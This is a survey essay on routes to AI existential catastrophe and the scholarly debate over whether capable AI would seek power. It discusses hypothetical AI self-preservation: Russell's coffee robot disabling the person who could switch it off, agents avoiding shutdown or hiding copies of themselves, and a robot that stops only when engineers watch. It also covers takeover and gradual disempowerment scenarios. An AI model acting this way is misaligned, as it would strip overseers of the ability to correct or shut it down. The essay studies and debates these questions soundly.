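AI might also leave people too little time to step in. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the captain and political officer of a Soviet submarine agreed to launch a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, the flotilla commander, happened to be on board and talked the captain out of it. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that automated forces could escalate a conflict before anyone could intervene. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the American decisions and believed the group would have chosen a much riskier course if it had had to decide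 within 24 hours.

Some of these accidents would involve a loss of control, but the machine would not have to resist anyone or want anything. Wiener's war machine, for example, destroys the country while playing the game its makers gave it.

### Harm with no single culprit

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a two-part catastrophe as an alternative to the stereotype of a malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise. In the first part, "going out with a whimper", machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure. A system that has to reduce reported crime, for instance, might discourage victims from reporting it. If every institution did something similar, the figures would improve while life got worse. The second part, "going out with a bang", is much closer to a takeover. Training produces influence-seeking patterns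 of behaviour, which eventually cause a sudden breakdown.

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described a more clearly collective failure in 2023, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) quotes their account at length. In their scenario, companies automate their decisions to work faster. They then prefer to trade with other automated companies because those deals close faster, and companies that keep people in charge lose business. Eventually the automated companies form a closed "production web" in which they supply one another. They no longer need people as workers or customers, so they have no business reason to protect human well-being.

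No company in this story has to break the law or intend harm. As Chin notes, investigators may be unable to trace the harm to any single agent, which would make it hard for a court to decide who should pay.

In 2024, Critch estimated a 50% chance, in addition to the other risks he sees, that humanity will gradually cede the Earth to AI and die out as a result. He expected pollution, exhausted resources or war to cause the deaths. This is one researcher's judgement, and the production web does not by itself make extinction that likely, because governments that still answered to people could stop the companies.

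### A human group that seizes power

Dictators have always depended on other people, such as soldiers and tax officials, who can refuse to obey. A president or company chief who controlled the most capable AI could replace many of them with machines that would not refuse. The leader could also use the AI to watch the population and identify opponents before they had time to organise. The leader could then cancel elections with little support from anyone else.

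*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* treats this human takeover as a separate danger from a takeover by AI. Better technical control over AI could make the human danger worse, because a coup leader needs machines that follow orders reliably. The paper therefore suggests the political remedies of spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries and ensuring that many parties keep access to the best models.

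Such a coup would be an existential catastrophe only if the resulting regime lasted. Revolts, foreign enemies and the deaths of rulers have ended many dictatorships. AI could make revolt much harder, and a worldwide regime would have no foreign enemies. But its rulers would still die, and their successors might choose differently.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues that researchers have concentrated too much on *decisive* risk, the possibility of abrupt, large-scale events that cause extinction or an unrecoverable decline. *Accumulative* risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society's ability to recover, until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

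Her main example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake recordings and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People no longer trust the same sources of information, so they struggle to agree on a response. Governments are too busy with crises at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

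The scenario depends on the earlier damage, because a society with more trust and more stable markets might have recovered from the same attack. Governments could therefore reduce the existential risk by dealing with problems that few people would call existential, such as fraud and unemployment. Kasirzadeh objects to the common practice of treating these ethical and social risks separately from existential risk.

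She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is much more closely connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that disruption can spread fast, but it is weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent. Most economies recovered within a few years, partly because connected countries could share vaccines and goods.

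Another objection is that nobody could predict how so many small disruptions would combine. Kasirzadeh takes this as a reason to monitor each sector and share the data, as financial regulators do when they watch for risks to the whole banking system. But she leaves open where the dangerous thresholds lie, so it is not yet clear when monitors should issue a warning. The hardest thing to predict on this route is how society will react, so knowing exactly what each AI would do might not help much.

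### How people could lose influence slowly

Kulveit and colleagues describe a route to catastrophe that, unlike Kasirzadeh's, need not involve a crash. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people's interests fairly well partly because these systems cannot work without people. People steer them deliberately by voting and shopping, but also have influence because the systems need human work. This second influence is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. In the United States, for example, workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century.

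Suppose a democracy's government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on its citizens' work. A general strike that halves those taxes cuts its revenue by 40%, so ministers have to negotiate. Companies then replace most workers with AI, because companies that keep their workers lose customers to those that switch. Taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages, until citizens' work provides only 10% of revenue. A strike that halved the taxes on work would then cut revenue by only 5%.

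If most people lived on payments from the state, the immediate problem of poverty would be solved, but the government would gain leverage over the people who used to have leverage over it. Ministers would also gain less from good schools, since the economy would not need educated workers, and more from pleasing the companies that pay most of the tax.

The police and army are next to be automated. Governments have had to avoid provoking their soldiers too much, because soldiers can refuse orders or let an uprising succeed. But a rival country has automated its forces, and generals warn that their own country will fall behind. Citizens might have blocked the change when they could still stop the economy, but now they have much less to bargain with. Once machines do the policing, protest loses most of its power too.

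Elections may continue throughout, but a government that ignored the result would no longer have much to fear from strikes, unpaid taxes or mutiny. Even an honest winner might struggle to change anything, because AI systems would draft new laws and advise ministers on what existing ones mean. People might need a revolution to regain their influence, but by then they would have lost the means to carry one out.

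Culture could also come to depend less on people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that an ideology needs living followers to spread it, which has limited how much it can harm those followers. If AI systems could write, spread and respond to ideas without people, an ideology could survive even if it destroyed its human followers. People might also prefer patient AI companions to one another, and find it harder to organise.

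Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people may be rich but lose their share of influence, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment could lead to absolute disempowerment if AI companies could outbid people for land and energy. A person might then have plenty of films and cheap medicines but be unable to afford a home.

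Owning shares in AI companies may not protect people, even though owners receive profits whether or not they work. Kulveit and colleagues cite the example of England's landed aristocracy, which started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Shares are also worth little if nobody with power will enforce the owners' rights.

### Would people let it happen?

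The best historical evidence for the argument comes from *rentier states*, which rely largely on income from sources such as oil. Kulveit and colleagues note that such states depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. But Norway became a major oil producer and remained a democracy. It already had strong democratic institutions, and it still needed its citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Its example suggests that democratic institutions can survive when a state relies less on its citizens for revenue, but not that they would survive if the state no longer needed its citizens at all.

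In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts like those of Kasirzadeh and Kulveit include feedback that makes each problem worse but none that slows it down, so society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. But people would notice, argue and organise, and might limit AI or divert its development. Jedlička adds that some of the most serious disruption may come from how society reacts to the expectation of very powerful AI, not only from the technology itself.

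This is a serious gap. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but their arguments don't prove that it would fail. They expect growing companies to use their wealth to influence politics and public opinion. They also expect countries that give up the benefits of AI to lose ground to others. Finally, they warn that protecting one system can weaken another. For example, state payments can protect people's incomes but increase the state's power over them.

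The resignations, lawsuits and bills of autumn 2026 support Jedlička's view that people will react, but most of them were about sudden disaster. People may find it harder to organise against a change that makes them richer each year, and they would have to act while governments and companies still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want early measurements, such as AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes.

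### Is this a takeover under another name?

If the slide left AI systems in permanent control of the world, it would meet the definition of a takeover, even if it were slow and peaceful. Someone could use this to defend the claim that existential catastrophe requires takeover, but the definition would then include cases in which no AI ever sought power, and tests for power-seeking would miss them.

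The slide could also end without AI in control. A few people might own and direct all the machines while everyone else lost their influence, or competition might push companies and governments in a direction that no person or machine had chosen. Either outcome could be permanent.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales defines a takeover as AI systems actively seizing power, and he sets slower forms of disempowerment aside. He then distinguishes three losses people could suffer: *domination*, in which AI has illegitimate power over them; *incapacitation*, in which they can no longer build good lives for themselves; and *disenfranchisement*, in which humanity no longer influences the shape of civilisation.

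People could suffer one without the others. Bales imagines humans who keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society while AI systems control the rest of the galaxy. Those humans would be largely disenfranchised but could still live well. Relative disempowerment is similar, except that people and machines would share the Earth. As with Butler's gentle takeover, people who agree on all the facts could disagree about whether this would be an existential catastrophe.

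Bales also warns against assuming that people must lose whatever power AI gains. A researcher who cures cancer becomes more powerful, but so do the patients. AI would disempower people if it took resources they needed or used its power to control them. He thinks the most radical losses are likely only under strong assumptions, especially that AI systems have goals so large and long-lasting that they never have enough resources.

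AI systems would also have little reason to control people unless they could use human labour or were at risk from human interference. Bales therefore suggests that domination may require a "Goldilocks zone", in which machines are strong enough to overpower people but weak enough to need them or be at risk from them.

Bales's doubts do less to weaken the case for gradual disempowerment. He acknowledges that many systems with small goals could together take so much that people had too little left, just as locusts strip a field although each eats only a little. Gradual disempowerment could therefore happen without any AI having unlimited ambitions, but only if institutions kept handing over work and decisions after the harm became apparent.

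### Would honest AI advisers help?

If AI advisers were competent and cared about people's interests, they should notice the slide and warn everyone. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* only partly accepts the common view that once people have aligned AI, they can use it to solve all their other problems. Some problems will arrive before such advisers do, and some agreements, such as one on how to share power, may be possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead.

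An adviser might also harm others by serving its client well. Suppose two countries would both be safer if neither automated its army, but each would be in danger if only the other did. An honest adviser to either country might have to recommend automation. Both countries could therefore end up with automated armies even if every adviser were perfectly aligned with its own client. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about companies and conclude that aligning individual AI systems is not enough.

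But a good adviser could also propose a treaty, work out how to verify it and explain the long-term cost of refusing. Rival governments have made arms-control agreements without such help. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest better forecasting tools and AI delegates to represent ordinary people. Advisers like these could make a big difference if people had them while they could still strike or vote out a government, but would help much less once people could no longer act on what they learned.

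### Catastrophic or existential?

Misuse and accidents could clearly be catastrophic, but showing that they could be existential takes a further argument. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish between extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, and argue that evidence of severe disruption does not establish any of the three. Someone who predicts extinction, for instance, has to explain why people in remote places would not survive and adapt.

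Hendrycks and colleagues say the Black Death killed 200 million people, which they compare to four billion deaths today. The societies it struck eventually recovered. Even a disease that killed 99% of eight billion people would leave 80 million, more than were alive at any one time for most of human history. Survivors might still fail to rebuild, particularly if the crisis also ruined farming or started a nuclear war.

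The table shows what else would have to happen on each route.

| Route | What would make it existential | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The attack reaches even isolated groups, or the survivors can never rebuild | People are widely dispersed and can adapt |
| Accident | Failures spread worldwide and destroy the means of repair | Most systems can be rebuilt, and some places depend on them less |
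| Interacting AIs or companies | They use up or pollute what people need, and nobody can stop them | Governments may step in while they still can |
| Human seizure of power | The regime becomes worldwide and permanent | Rulers die, and allies fall out |
| Slow loss of influence | People lose every practical way to regain it | People may resist early, or keep enough influence to recover |

Whether a catastrophe is existential depends on whether the loss is permanent, so the last two routes can qualify without killing many people. Compared with them, engineered disease has a clearer mechanism for mass death but a weaker one for permanent loss. The routes can also combine. A frightened public might accept permanent surveillance after an engineered pandemic, or governments might give emergency powers to an AI and never take them back.

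### What specialists expected

The most direct comparison of these scenarios is Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). In August 2020 they wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of each of five scenarios, or of something else:

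- a single hostile AI quickly becomes capable of dominating the world;
- several AIs that training has accidentally taught to seek influence fail catastrophically, as in Christiano's "bang";
- AIs pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence, as in his "whimper";
- AI makes a war between humans much worse;
- people deliberately misuse AI.

The median estimate for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The averages were 15% to 18% for each of the five and 25% for "other scenarios". The averages add up to about a third for the first two scenarios, in which AIs seek or seize power, and about half for the other three. So as a group, these specialists did not think an existential catastrophe would require a takeover.

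However, the total for takeover depends on whether the whimper scenario counts as takeover. When the researchers grouped it with the first two scenarios, the median respondent gave the three combined 50%.

The figures are rough. On a scale from 0 to 6, the median respondent's confidence in their own answers was only 2, and for every scenario at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. The definition of an AI catastrophe was broad enough to include a nuclear war that a well-designed AI could have prevented, though some respondents may not have read it that way. Clarke and colleagues advised readers to treat the results with caution. Most respondents worked at organisations devoted to these risks, so they were not typical of AI researchers.

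Of the respondents, 69% said the scenario of a single hostile AI seemed less likely to them than it had in their first year in the field. They answered before ChatGPT was released and before Kasirzadeh and Kulveit described the slower routes in detail. Newer comparable figures are hard to find. In 2025, Chin chose six catastrophic risks to study. Leading AI companies typically test for three of them: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. Chin added gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict, partly because people increasingly took them seriously.

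## Whether usefulness of power means AI will seek it

AI systems will seize power only if they have a reason to try. Bostrom and MIRI think almost any goal would give them one, but LeCun disagrees. If he and other sceptics are right, takeover is not the default outcome, however unpredictable or badly regulated AI may be.

### Horns, elephants and coffee

In 2019, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador set out the sceptics' case in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our own evolution. Our ancestors were often violent primates, and intelligence helped them gain social rank and reproduce. But intelligence is only an adaptation, like claws or wings, and by itself it "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". AI systems never went through natural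 selection, so they did not need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

Zador and LeCun also cite other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans live mostly alone. In both species males do the fighting, usually over females, so dominance seems to be linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

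The psychologist Steven Pinker agrees. *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes his complaint that stories of AI doom project "a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". In ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, he adds that a system that turned people into paperclips because its goal was to make paperclips would be "artificially stupid". He doubts that any technologically sophisticated society would build such a system and give it power.

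Bostrom accepts much of this. His orthogonality thesis also separates intelligence from goals, and nobody in the debate denies that a clever animal or machine could lack a love of power. The dispute is over whether a machine that did not care about power for its own sake would still seek it as a means to something else.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks an AI would seek power if power helped it reach its goal, because "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In an online debate with LeCun and Zador after their article appeared, he described a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. There is a 1% chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that disables this person. Pressing the button raises its chance of success from 99% to 100%, so the best plan includes pressing it, even if the robot has no survival instinct or hatred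 of people.

LeCun replied that the robot would stop caring about its survival once it had delivered the coffee, and that its designers would have to be remarkably stupid to leave out safeguards. A safeguard would be easy to add here. If the robot's objective included a penalty for disabling a person, and the penalty was more than 1% of the value of the coffee, the robot would leave the button alone. Russell thought it would be much harder to specify the right objective for a powerful machine in the real world. He pointed out that Facebook had chosen the wrong objective when it maximised clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had changed the objective when the side effects emerged.

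By then the debate had moved on from evolution. LeCun was relying on people to notice and correct a bad objective, and Facebook's software could not resist correction. A more capable AI might resist, as Bostrom argues.

### Counting the outcomes

A critic could say that Russell gave his robot a particular goal to get the answer he wanted. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead asked how many possible goals would make avoiding shutdown the best choice for an agent.

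Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If we don't know its goal and treat all ten outcomes as equally likely to be its favourite, there is a nine in ten chance that it does better by staying on.

The proof of the general result works by swapping values. For any goal on which being off is best, exchanging the value of being off with the value of one of the other outcomes produces a goal on which staying on is best. Every goal that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours staying on, so among all the reshuffled versions of a goal, at least as many favour staying on as favour shutdown. Turner and colleagues mean only this when they write that something holds for "most" goals. The figure of nine in ten comes from the numbers in the example, not from the theorem.

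"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a position as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over its possible goals. If each outcome gets a random score between 0 and 1, an agent with one outcome available can expect 0.5, and an agent that can pick the best of nine can expect 0.9. Staying on gives an agent more power because it leaves more outcomes available than being shut off, which has nothing to do with human psychology. By the same reasoning, staying alive in Pac-Man is the best strategy under most ways of rewarding the player, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real scoring.

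However, the option that gives an agent more power is not always the best one for it. Suppose one road leads to three destinations and a shorter road leads to only two of them. The longer road gives more power, but an agent whose favourite destination is picked at random should take it only one time in three, when the shorter road doesn't lead to its favourite.

The result about shutdown depends on several assumptions:

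- The agent always finds the best possible plan for its goal. Real systems rarely do.
- The world has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in.
- The agent cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. If it cared only about the next moment, it would compare being off with a single next state, and a random goal would be as likely to favour either.
- No outcome is more likely than another to be the agent's favourite.

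The last assumption matters a great deal because developers do not choose goals at random. If they made being off fifty times as likely to be the agent's favourite as each of the other nine outcomes, the chance that the agent would prefer shutdown would be 50 in 59, or about 85%, even though the number of outcomes had not changed. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good goal, but add that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage bad kinds of power-seeking.

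They also warn that they have not proved that a superintelligent AI would seek power. They only conjecture that very patient agents would gather resources at other agents' expense. The word "automatically" therefore fairly describes how a perfect planner with a blindly chosen, long-term goal would usually respond to shutdown, but the theorem does not show that the planner would take over the world.

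### When the agent cannot choose what happens next

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow starts from the same ignorance about an AI's goals but reaches a less worrying conclusion. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. If Sia faces a single choice between two actions, her desires are equally likely to favour either.

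This is compatible with the nine-in-ten result, which depends on the agent being able to choose what happens after it stays on. In that example, an agent that stays on can pick whichever of the nine outcomes it likes best. If chance picked the outcome instead, a random agent would prefer staying on to being off only half the time.

Gallow finds the same tendency when Sia can make further choices. Suppose she sees a different prize each day and must either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. If there are ten prizes, the first is her favourite only one time in ten, so she will usually wait. He also finds that she is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance and, in many situations, to keep her present desires. But he finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources, better technology or greater intelligence.

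An agent can prefer having more choices without preferring to stay alive. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive but ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Random desires make her more likely to play, because playing allows more possible futures and she has no special dislike of death.

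Gallow also objects to the inference, in Bostrom's original argument, that an agent will probably pursue something because it would be useful to have. A billion dollars would help Gallow reach his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money. Likewise, an AI that wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would fail at its task if it stopped to develop advanced technology.

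Defenders often reply that gaining resources would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so this reply assumes something about the AI's desires. His answer is only partly convincing, because the time and risk a plan involves depend partly on ability, and greater ability can turn a bad plan into a good one. If an AI could take over a thousand computers in a second, doing so would delay the milk by at most a second, whatever else the AI wanted.

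Philosophers also disagree about whether a rational agent would protect its goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality, the skill of choosing means to one's ends, does not require this. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it is not failing to serve any goal it has. One reply on LessWrong is that developers will probably build AIs that want to preserve their goals, because humans are roughly like that and nobody has a good plan for building very useful AIs that are not. This may be right, but it is a prediction about what developers will build and does not show that rationality requires agents to protect their goals.

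Gallow concludes that Bostrom's thesis contains "some grains of truth" but does not show that catastrophe is the default. He also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". If people have to pick a number between one and a billion, they are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to pick either. In the same way, an AI might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening and still be very unlikely to do it.

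### How far power can predict behaviour

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis against Gallow and against David Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*. Tarsney drops the assumption that an agent collects rewards over time in a particular kind of environment. His agents can rank final outcomes in any way, and they choose the plan with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

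He calls an agent's goals random if no outcome is more likely than another to receive any particular value, no set of goals is ruled out in advance, and the agent is not indifferent between all outcomes. He defines power as the ability to bring about a wide range of lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. "Wide range" can mean several things, so he proves results for four versions. In each, position A gives more power than position B.

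| What makes A more powerful than B | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| A offers every lottery that B offers, and some others | Is more likely to choose A |
| A lets the agent improve on B's lotteries in every direction | Almost certainly chooses A |
| A offers more than B once the outcomes are relabelled | Is at least as likely to choose A |
| A improves on B in every direction once the outcomes are relabelled | Is more likely to choose A |

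We can compare positions that lead to different outcomes by relabelling the outcomes. For instance, suppose one list has five French wines and another has three Italian wines. Neither list includes the other, but if we gave the Italian wines French names, their list would be part of the French one, so the French list gives more power. If an agent's tastes are random, its favourite of the eight wines will be on the French list five times in eight.

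These results support some items on Bostrom's list. A surviving agent can choose to do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do, so survival gives it at least as many lotteries to choose from. Free information never removes an option, since the agent can ignore what it learns. Tarsney makes a weaker case for resources such as money and computing power, because these would have to help with every possible goal.

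In real life, however, most choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will tend to do. His proof uses two positions, which can be illustrated with ten possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 25%, and the other nine share the remaining 75% equally.

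An agent that likes nine outcomes and hates one will choose the shield, which guarantees it an outcome it likes, compared with a chance of about 92% under the magnet. An agent that likes only one outcome will choose the magnet, which gives it a 25% chance of that outcome, compared with 11% under the shield. Neither position gives more power in a sense that predicts both choices, so predicting them requires some knowledge of the agents' goals.

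This problem disappears if the agent could gain absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power includes everything any other position offers, so it never ranks below another position. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks his results predict much more about AI systems with a good chance of gaining such power than about systems with many strong rivals, where nobody can hope to gain it and seeking it is risky.

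Even then, an agent must decide whether trying to take power is worth the risk. Suppose absolute power is worth 1 to an AI and a failed attempt is worth 0. If the AI can expect 0.95 without trying, it should try only if its chance of success is above 95%. If it can expect only 0.05, any chance above 5% is enough. An AI that is easily satisfied may therefore leave people in charge even when it could probably overpower them, whereas one that people can rarely satisfy might try even with a small chance of success.

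Whether an AI would have reason to seek power depends partly on how suddenly it could gain a decisive advantage, which Soares and Carlsmith dispute. If one system could seize nearly everything at little risk, it would be more accurate to say that most goals would "automatically" give an AI reason to do so. An AI with the same goals might do better to earn resources through work if thousands of similar systems were watching one another.

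Tarsney leaves two questions open. One is whether an AI might dislike seeking power for its own sake. He thinks that if we knew nothing about the AI, such a dislike would be no more likely than an attraction to power, but developers could try to train an AI to have it. The other is whether gaining power means taking it from others. He imagines friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that each would accept any topping another suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza without taking power from the others. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way.

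### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that defenders of the takeover argument have not proved the claim they need. He distinguishes three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- **Goal Realization**: some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal Pursuit**: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
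- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit**: they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power in an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad would find more money useful, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Most people sometimes seek money or influence, but few would seriously harm others to get it, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Anyone who argues that AI systems would try has to show that they would care very little about what happened to people.

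Carlsmith tries to fill this gap with misalignment, but Thorstad points out that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To be dangerous, an AI would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or value something else so much that it outweighed that harm.

Suppose an AI counts disempowering humanity as a loss of 1,000 points and each new theorem it proves as a gain of one. If taking over would let it prove a million more theorems, the loss is far too small to deter it. But if theorems add no points after the first 500, the same loss is enough. The danger therefore depends on whether the AI's other goals have a limit, as well as on how much it cares about people.

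Thorstad doubts that training will produce such extreme failures in advanced systems. Russell imagined an AI that gives everyone on Earth tumours because its makers asked it to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When Thorstad put the idea to the language model GPT-4o, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Researchers once trained a simple program to open chests, and it learned to collect keys instead. Thorstad thinks a system trained on much of what humans have written is much less likely to make that mistake.

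The conversation is good evidence that GPT-4o understood the moral objection. It is much weaker evidence of what a more capable system would do if it had the means, since a system with bad aims could give the same answer. Thorstad's point still counts against stories in which an AI does something monstrous because it takes an instruction too literally.

Thorstad's first of three objections to the theorems is that they concern shutdown, and an agent can avoid shutdown without wanting to disempower humanity. It might keep itself running by being useful, hiding copies of itself or asking politely. It might also want more options for a harmless goal, such as saving the whales. A defender can fairly reply that people would already have lost control of a system they could not switch off, although this would still be well short of takeover.

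His second objection is about how to count outcomes. Suppose engineers replace the single off state in the ten-outcome example with a place called Dreamland, which an agent can never leave. It contains 91 harmless states, and in each one the agent counts sheep slightly differently. There are now 100 possible outcomes, so an agent with random goals finds its favourite in Dreamland 91 times out of 100. If the counting argument is sound, engineers could remove the danger by telling AI systems about Dreamland.

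The obvious reply is that hardly any agent would care how it counted sheep, so the 91 states should count as one. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply but thinks it gives up the counting argument, because which outcomes are different enough to count separately depends on what the agent cares about. A defender could say that outcomes outside Dreamland differ in ways that matter to useful machines, such as whether a letter arrives or a bridge stands up. That is reasonable, but it relies on a judgement about which goals AI systems will have, and the theorem was supposed to hold without such a judgement.

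His third objection is that reshuffled goals reveal little about an agent that has learned its actual goals. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If someone swapped the values he places on these two outcomes, he would rather rob her, but it does not follow that he is lucky not to be a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of reshuffled versions of him that would commit a crime, but it does not make him more dangerous.

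This is the most damaging of his objections if training resembles a good upbringing, but it is much less damaging if training leaves important parts of a system's goals to chance, as MIRI expects. The theorem cannot show which is true, because its mathematics does not include training.

### Machines that only partly pursue goals

All the formal results describe agents that consistently choose the best plan by a single standard. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts doubts that useful AI systems must be like that. No physical machine can do all the calculation that perfect consistency requires, so every real agent, including every human, falls short of it. Grace calls agents that fall short "pseudo-agents". They range from thermostats, which barely pursue anything, to a machine that would build a mining empire to keep a room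 at 68 degrees.

She imagines a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of simple rules, such as moving north when in the hallway. It would reliably tidy the house, but it would not look for new ways to do so, and nothing in its rules would lead it to stop its owner from switching it off. It might work well for years without becoming more consistent or ambitious.

Some researchers expect inconsistent systems to make themselves more consistent, because inconsistency wastes opportunities. Grace replies that such an attempt might fail. An agent that prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears and pears to apples could adjust one of these preferences and still have circular preferences. The pressure to become consistent might also be too slow to matter.

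She also expects customers to limit how single-mindedly their machines pursue goals. If relentless pursuit tends to end in disaster, it should also cause smaller problems that customers notice. Employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who will try anything to help the company. But she grants that customers will accept more risk than is good for society, because other people bear some of the harm.

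In one of her 2022 scenarios, most demand was for systems that turn an input into an output, such as a description into a picture. Companies now compete to sell agents that complete long tasks, and a robot that only followed fixed rules would not be much use for many of those tasks. But her distinction still matters, because an agent can work on a project for a week without being willing to do whatever it takes to finish it.

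Whether an AI seeks power also depends on how far ahead its goals reach. Someone who mainly wants to win a timed chess game should not spend that time developing a better chess program. Grace notes that people often plan years ahead but rarely a hundred years, so companies may have little reason to train AI systems with such long-term goals. This offers less protection if an AI could take over quickly, because even a month-long goal would then leave enough time.

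Even an agent with a long-term goal has to consider how difficult a takeover would be. Grace writes that she wants some good romance in her life, and that ruling the universe would help if it took no effort, but it would be so difficult that the idea is laughable. A takeover would probably be easier for an AI, but she thinks people have mostly assumed that it would be easy enough to be the AI's best plan. An AI trying to increase Amazon's market share, for example, might persuade everyone to buy far too much and still never find murder a good strategy.

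Grace also applies the case for AI doom to corporations. They pursue goals, can do things no individual can, seek power and do not share all of humanity's values. They cause serious problems, but few people expect them to end the world. Defenders of the argument can reply that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders and need air and food. This is a strong reply, but she points out that it adds to the original argument, because the danger then comes from AI's independence from people and not only from its goals and great ability.

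Grace still regards existential risk from AI as a reasonable concern, because enough of these uncertainties might turn out badly, but she does not see how anyone could be nearly certain of catastrophe. If she is right, even highly capable agents would not "automatically" seek power. Whether they did would depend on how consistently they pursue their goals, how far ahead they look and what they would have to give up to gain power.

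### From random goals to trained ones

Defenders of the takeover argument can answer some of these criticisms without assuming random goals or perfect planning. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's doctoral thesis, extends the theory from perfect planners to learned behaviour. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Turner and Tadepalli showed in 2022 that the tendency to seek power holds for a broad class of "retargetable" decision-makers, which can be redirected to different goals and need not find the best plan. This weakens the objection that real machines are imperfect planners, but the result describes a pattern across many possible goals and does not predict what a particular system will do.

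*The Veto Variable* also describes work by Krakovna and Kramar (2023), who considered only the goals that fit a system's training instead of all possible goals. They argue that an agent that learns one of these goals will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Suppose engineers train a robot to carry boxes and never interrupt it during training. The goals "carry boxes" and "carry boxes unless someone tells you to stop" would earn the same score, so nothing in the training favours the safer goal.

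The engineers could then interrupt the robot during training and reward it for stopping. This would rule out the goal of carrying boxes whatever happens, but a robot that always stops when told would still earn the same score as one that does so only when the engineers are watching. Better training can rule out more goals, and the dispute is about how many dangerous ones will remain and how likely training is to produce one. MIRI expects many to remain, while Thorstad expects a system that understands morality well to end up with one of the better goals.

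*The Veto Variable* notes that Turner himself has argued that trained systems do not optimise reward. A trained system need not pursue the reward that shaped it, just as a dog that learned to sit for biscuits may go on sitting when there are none. A theorem about the best way to earn reward may therefore tell us little about a trained system. It is still an open question whether today's most advanced models treat shutdown as something to avoid, and only experiments can answer it.

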